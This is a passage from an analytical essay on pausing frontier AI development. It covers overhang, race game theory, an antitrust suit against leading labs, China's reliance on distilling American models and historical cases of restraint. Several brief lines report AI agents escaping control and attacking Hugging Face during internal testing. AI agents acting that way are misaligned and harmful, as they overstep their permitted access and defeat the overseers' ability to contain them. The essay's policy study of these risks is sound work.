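All of this depends on being able to measure the hazard. Nobody can currently tell a risk of 1 per cent a month from one of 3 per cent, and assessors who relied on a misleading test might approve a pause that was far too short. Gan acknowledges that the model idealises measurement and enforcement. The model implies that governments should try to find out how far safety research reduces danger before they promise that a pause of a given length will be enough.

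### Overhang

A pause can also store up trouble for later. An *overhang* is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose that the supply of computing power quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, the estimate the MIRI researchers use. After a two-year pause, the possible jump depends on what continued in the meantime:

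| What continues during the pause | Increase in effective computing power when it ends |
|---|---|
| Chip production and research into better methods | 16 × 9 = 144 times |
| Chip production only | 16 times |
| Research into better methods only | 9 times |
| Neither | None |

After a pause, developers could go straight from today's models to far stronger ones. They would otherwise have made the same 144-fold advance in two yearly steps of 12 times each, and could have studied the models in between.

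Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* made overhang a central objection to a pause. Belrose, who then studied the inner workings of AI at the research group EleutherAI, argued that a pause would make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely, drive research into secrecy or to countries with looser rules, and restrict alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought these researchers made progress mainly by testing ideas on capable models.

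Belrose's point about research was stronger in 2023 than it is now, and Amodei accepts it only for the models of that time. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study mostly experimented on small, openly available models, so a ban on training stronger models would not have stopped them. Her objection still applies to any failure that appears only in models nobody has built yet.

One reply to the overhang argument is that governments could lift a limit in stages, raising the permitted computing power each time and requiring developers to study each new generation. This works only if the authorities remain in charge when the pause ends. If an international agreement collapsed because a member walked out, nobody could impose the stages, and every developer would have a reason to use its stored computing power immediately. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project worries about this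 kind of ending.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Developers wait while their models are relatively safe, then use the extra computing power built up during the pause (the overhang) to get through the dangerous stages more quickly. On the same assumption, slowing development steadily over the same period raises the risk by about 5 points, because people spend longer with every dangerous model.

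This result depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts at almost everything, perhaps because systems still under human control can then help align their successors. The other is that developing AI twice as fast only doubles the danger per month, so the total danger of each advance stays the same. If rushing makes developers careless or leaves them no time to notice a fault, the monthly danger more than doubles, and overhang could make the pause harmful.

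Limits on chips and research shrink the jump, as the table shows. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research but would normally let chip production continue, so most of the overhang would come from hardware. Members could agree to produce fewer chips, but this would make the pause more disruptive, because hospitals and businesses need chips to run existing models.

Research limits could also slow safety work, because safety and capability research overlap. The automated researchers reduced deception and other faults by inventing new training methods, and a ban on better training methods might block some of that work. If a cautious regulator blocked half of the useful safety research, *r* in the earlier example would fall from 0.05 to 0.025. The pause would then have to last 16 months instead of 8, longer than the 12 months the country could spare.

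## Whether restraint can survive competition

A country can delay development by 12 months without falling behind only if its rivals are at least that far behind or stop as well. Whoever slows down bears the disadvantages alone, while the lower risk benefits everyone, including competitors who carried on. A company or government can therefore believe that everyone should slow down and still speed up.

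### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or speed up. Advanced AI will be worth 100 points, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one speeds up, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each developer that speeds up also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows their expected points, with A's first.

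| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| A speeds up | 72, 18 | 40.5, 40.5 |

If B holds back, A can expect 72 points from speeding up (90 per cent of 80) and 50 from holding back. If B speeds up, A can expect 40.5 from speeding up too and 18 from holding back. A therefore does better by speeding up whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 40.5 points each, although each would have had 50 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and developers can be caught in one even when they fully understand the danger.

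A greater danger changes the outcome. Let *r* be the chance that a developer who speeds up causes a catastrophe. Against a rival that holds back, speeding up pays only if:

80 × (1 − *r*) > 50, which means *r* < 37.5%

Against a rival that is also speeding up, it pays only if:

50 × (1 − *r*)² > 20 × (1 − *r*), which means *r* < 60%

| Risk from each developer that speeds up | If the rival holds back | If the rival speeds up | Likely result |
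|---|---|---|---|
| Below 37.5% | Speed up | Speed up | Both speed up |
| 37.5% to 60% | Hold back | Speed up | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Above 60% | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

At a risk of 40 per cent, for example, each side gets 50 points if both hold back and 18 if both speed up. Neither wants to cheat, but neither wants to be the only one holding back, which earns 12 points. They need a reason to trust each other more than a way to punish each other. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), criticises the habit of treating AI as an arms race worth winning, when the winner might be building something that kills everyone.

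In practice, the outcome depends on how large each side believes the risk to be. If A puts it at 40 per cent and B at 10, B will speed up whatever A does, and A's best reply is to speed up too. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. In this model, a leader who believes that has no reason to hold back, however worried the other side is.

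Reliable verification can help even when the risk is low. Suppose both developers promise to hold back, and inspectors have a probability *v* of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to speed up as well. With a risk of 10 per cent, the cheat gets 40.5 points if the inspectors succeed and 72 if they fail. Keeping the promise brings 50, so cheating is not worthwhile if:

40.5 × *v* + 72 × (1 − *v*) < 50, which means *v* > 70%

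If the risk were 30 per cent, inspectors would need to catch only about one cheat in five. So verification doesn't have to be perfect, but the other side must be able to respond before the cheat's lead becomes decisive.

Inspections could also make a race more dangerous by revealing too much. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that can finish sooner by skimping on safety. In their model, the danger rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close can see how much it might gain by taking more risk. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a rival was keeping to a limit without disclosing how near it was to winning.

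### Why costly precautions face the same problem

"Holding back" in the table could be any measure that slows down the developer who adopts it, such as a pause, months of testing, or moving most of a company's computers to safety research. If skipping the tests brings a developer 80 of the 100 points, the dilemma is the same.

Precautions that cause little delay can survive competition. Suppose monitoring software slows a developer so little that skipping it gives only a 52 to 48 advantage over a rival that uses it. At a risk of 10 per cent, if the rival uses the software, using it too brings 50 points and skipping it brings about 47. If the rival skips it, using it brings 43 and skipping it brings 40.5. Using the software is better in both cases, so both developers will install it without an agreement. With these numbers, developers stop adopting precautions on their own once skipping them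 would shift the split beyond about 55 to 45.

Anyone who rejects a pause merely because rivals would ignore it cannot consistently rely on voluntary precautions that take just as much time. Amodei avoids this inconsistency by asking for a law, but under a national law the same problem arises in competition between countries.

### Pledges that depend on a lead

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version in force from 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

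This is a reasonable policy for a company that expects its rivals to carry on, since by pausing it would lose its place without making the world much safer. But it offers little protection in a close race, because a company is most likely to pause when it has a comfortable lead, and often none does. OpenAI's framework makes a similar exception if a competitor releases a dangerous system. Conditional promises like these can keep two companies cautious while both behave well, but once one loosens its standards, the other is free to do the same.

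Anthropic nevertheless held back on its own in November, delaying training by six weeks and pausing releases. Eadicicco reports that Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays". They came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Its valuation was $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. Its shares still rose on the news, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also facing growing criticism from safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

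The delay shows that a company under commercial pressure can exercise some restraint without waiting for its rivals, but six weeks may be too short to change the order of the leading companies, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic would give up first place. The rise in its share price is also weak evidence that investors want caution, since they may have thought the delay too small to matter or expected stricter rules to hurt other companies more.

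### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but American competition law makes that legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who prove they were harmed by such an agreement can recover three times their losses. A company can decide on its own to release a weaker product or wait a year, but if competitors agree to do so, a court may treat them much as it would treat car makers who agreed not to improve their engines.

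Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court replied that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. By that reasoning, AI companies that think competition is dangerous should ask Congress for an exception.

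Amodei anticipated the problem in September, when he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin the work. They may have meant different kinds of cooperation, since companies can match each other's evaluators without agreeing on how fast to develop models.

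Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They also claim that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July statement in which employees of the leading laboratories acknowledged the pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

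The plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" in which AI companies restrain themselves collectively and nobody is individually accountable. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

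The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving that the companies agreed to slow down. Several executives have said publicly that slower progress would be wise, which is not the same as promising one another to slow down, and OpenAI had already paused some training in August for its own reasons. But even a failed lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because companies have to pay lawyers and hand over internal messages.

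The case is still at an early stage. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that in October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and take its part to private arbitration. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had since refused to let SpaceXAI leave. The judge decided only who must defend the case together, not whether anyone broke the law, and the plaintiffs had still only proposed to represent subscribers across the country.

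Legal risk may also discourage cooperation that would not slow anyone down. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter laboratories from testing models jointly, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the benefits are clear. He looks for ways to permit such cooperation without abandoning the core principles of competition law. An exemption for sharing warnings about dangerous behaviour would be fairly easy to define, but one for agreeing on release dates would be much easier to abuse. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because Congress would be restraining competition rather than the companies.

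### How far China depends on American models

Such a law would not bind developers in China. But in December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published estimates suggesting that a slowdown by American companies could also slow Chinese ones, contrary to the common assumption that they would continue at the same speed and eventually take the lead. Chinese models are about six to seven months behind the American frontier, it says, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work.

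It calls this kind of following *drafting*, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind the leader. One method is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Followers can also copy published techniques, buy older training data cheaply or steal secrets.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the difference of six and a half months to distillation, based on experiments by DeepSeek and other limited evidence. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole contributes slightly more.

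The 13-month figure is consistent with the overhang example, where effective computing power grows 12-fold a year and so takes a little over 13 months to grow 16-fold. The estimate for distillation is less certain. The true gap may also be wider than Epoch's figure, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's writer would add two months to account for this delay.

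ChinaTalk considers two ways for the United States to slow down:

| American policy | Effect on the lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the computing power or automated research that companies can use | They lose part of the lead, but probably not all of it | Each advance takes several times more computing power, so even a large cut costs relatively few months |
| Keep new models private for longer while development continues | The real gap probably lasts and might widen | Chinese developers have fewer new models to learn from |

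On the same scale, where a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, American companies would lose about three months of their lead by giving up half of their computing power. Keeping models private would set them back even less, but it does the least to prevent loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them.

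How long a slowdown could last depends heavily on how much Chinese developers rely on learning from American models. Suppose American companies slowed to half speed while Chinese developers' own resources kept improving at the old rate. If those developers needed no help, they would close a seven-month gap in 14 months. If they would be 13 months behind without American models to learn from, they could not overtake for 26 months, because once they caught up, nobody would be ahead of them to learn from. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on sale, nearly match them after seven months and overtake after about 13.

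These figures assume steady progress. If a Chinese company automated AI research while its American rivals were going at half speed, it might pull ahead much sooner than the figures suggest. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese developers have gained most from following the leaders in programming, where they are also closest to the United States. Because programming is the most important skill for building better AI, an average gap of seven months may overstate the safety margin.

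### What the chip restrictions reveal

Recent American restrictions partly test how dependent Chinese developers are. On 19 November, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for some foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made distillation harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic estimates that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

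Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on the new barriers to distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its current model.

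Other companies are less exposed. The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing power through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Losing both with no replacement would add a little under three months to China's lag on ChinaTalk's scale, though Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips to soften the loss. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the two kinds of restriction together could increase the lag to nine months.

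The delays support ChinaTalk's claim that Chinese progress depends on American models and chips, though most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources and the chip rule is only weeks old. The delays don't show what would happen if the restrictions lasted for years. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the restrictions may speed up the switch to Chinese chips. If so, the United States could slow its companies fairly safely for a year or two, but doing so later would be riskier.

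### Who expects China to take the lead

President Trump rejects a slowdown. According to a TechRadar article also called *Pacing the Frontier*, he said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". NPR reports that he said only China was happy about the proposal. In the race model, if the winner takes everything, holding back alone is a very bad choice unless the risk of catastrophe is very high. Even ChinaTalk expects direct limits on American companies to reduce their lead.

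Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. This supports ChinaTalk's case, although Anthropic gains commercially from tighter controls on its rivals. It also suggests that the US government could make a slowdown safer by enforcing those controls, as Amodei recommends.

China's government may have a different goal in AI from the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts weaker models for about ten years while it catches up in chips and concentrates on applying AI in areas such as manufacturing. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also finds the race framework too simple because the United States leads in large models and software agents while China leads in physical uses of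 AI. If so, the race model exaggerates what each country gains when the other slows down. But a country following this strategy might still take the lead if the leading country stopped.

According to TechRadar, Chinese officials called the proposal "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook" after Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous for the United States and the world. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

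These objections reveal a tension in Amodei's plan. Export controls make it safer for the United States to slow down, because China is less likely to overtake it. They also give Chinese leaders reason to think that an invitation to slow down is another way to keep China behind. An agreement would have to offer China something, most obviously access to chips, but Amodei wants to keep the controls.

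### The US–China dialogue

Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants the two countries to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that AI stays under human control. Amodei wrote in a September essay, quoted by NPR, that any deal must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that a violation would not threaten a country's military survival. In the race model, verification makes cheating easier to detect, and limiting the deal reduces what a cheater can gain.

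The two governments have agreed to much less than a freeze. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In his November essay, Amodei applauded the incident hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation.

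A hotline and a dialogue could make limits on training easier to negotiate, though they set no limits themselves. If a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped as OpenAI's did, a prompt report would help both countries contain the damage and might raise each side's estimate of the risk. Higher estimates would make an agreement easier because, in the model, two countries that both see a high risk need only trust each other, without the inspectors they would need if both saw a low risk.

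### When countries have held back before

Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint over technology has been more common than people assume. Human reproductive cloning is an example. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned cloning people, although the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. A company claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never proved it, and nobody has confirmed one since.

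Restraint on human cloning has held without inspectors, largely because cloning offered no military advantage and only a small market, and it was dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs. Such norms can still be fragile. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should yet do so.

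Nuclear tests had far greater military value, but in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept to the agreement. Other countries could detect the explosions and their fallout from far away, so cheating would have been nearly impossible to hide. France and China did not sign and carried on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

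The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded partly because it restricted so little. It left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on them, and the Soviets offered only three. Both countries carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Almost all of these were underground, which reduced radioactive fallout but allowed both countries to keep developing weapons.

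Without verification, a country can secretly break a weapons ban it has joined. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the Soviet Union secretly expanded its work, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines.

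In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who also defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had really stopped their own programme. So although Nixon's restraint was genuine, it did not persuade the Soviets, who could not verify it.

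The table compares these cases with frontier AI on the features that seem to matter most.

| | Human cloning | Atmospheric nuclear tests | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | None | High, though underground tests provided much of it | Disputed | High |
| Profit | Small | None | None from the weapons, but similar equipment makes medicines | Very large |
| Visibility | Low | Very high | Low | High for large data centres, low for research and for what a model is doing |
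| Capable actors | Many laboratories | Three at first, then five | Many states | A few companies, with others months behind |
| Result | No confirmed birth | Signatories complied | A major signatory cheated | Not yet known |

AI offers both great military value and enormous profits, so developers have stronger reasons to break a ban than anyone had in the other cases. The small number of leading companies and the size of their data centres make agreement easier, as similar features did for nuclear tests. But from outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same as one running hospital software.

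The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. If the technology is also deeply embedded in a country's armed forces and economy, close inspection reveals other secrets. AI has both features. An inspector who could tell whether chips were training a superintelligence might also learn about a government's cyberweapons or a company's best methods.

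A limit on large training runs, like the one in the MIRI draft, most resembles the 1963 treaty because it covers something inspectors can measure. Dangerous work could still continue where inspectors can't see it, as nuclear testing did underground, especially once better methods let developers train strong models on less equipment. Superintelligence also leaves less room for error than the other cases. The cloning norm could survive one cloned baby, and the ban on biological weapons outlasted a huge Soviet programme. A ban on superintelligence might not survive its first serious violation if its supporters are right about the danger.
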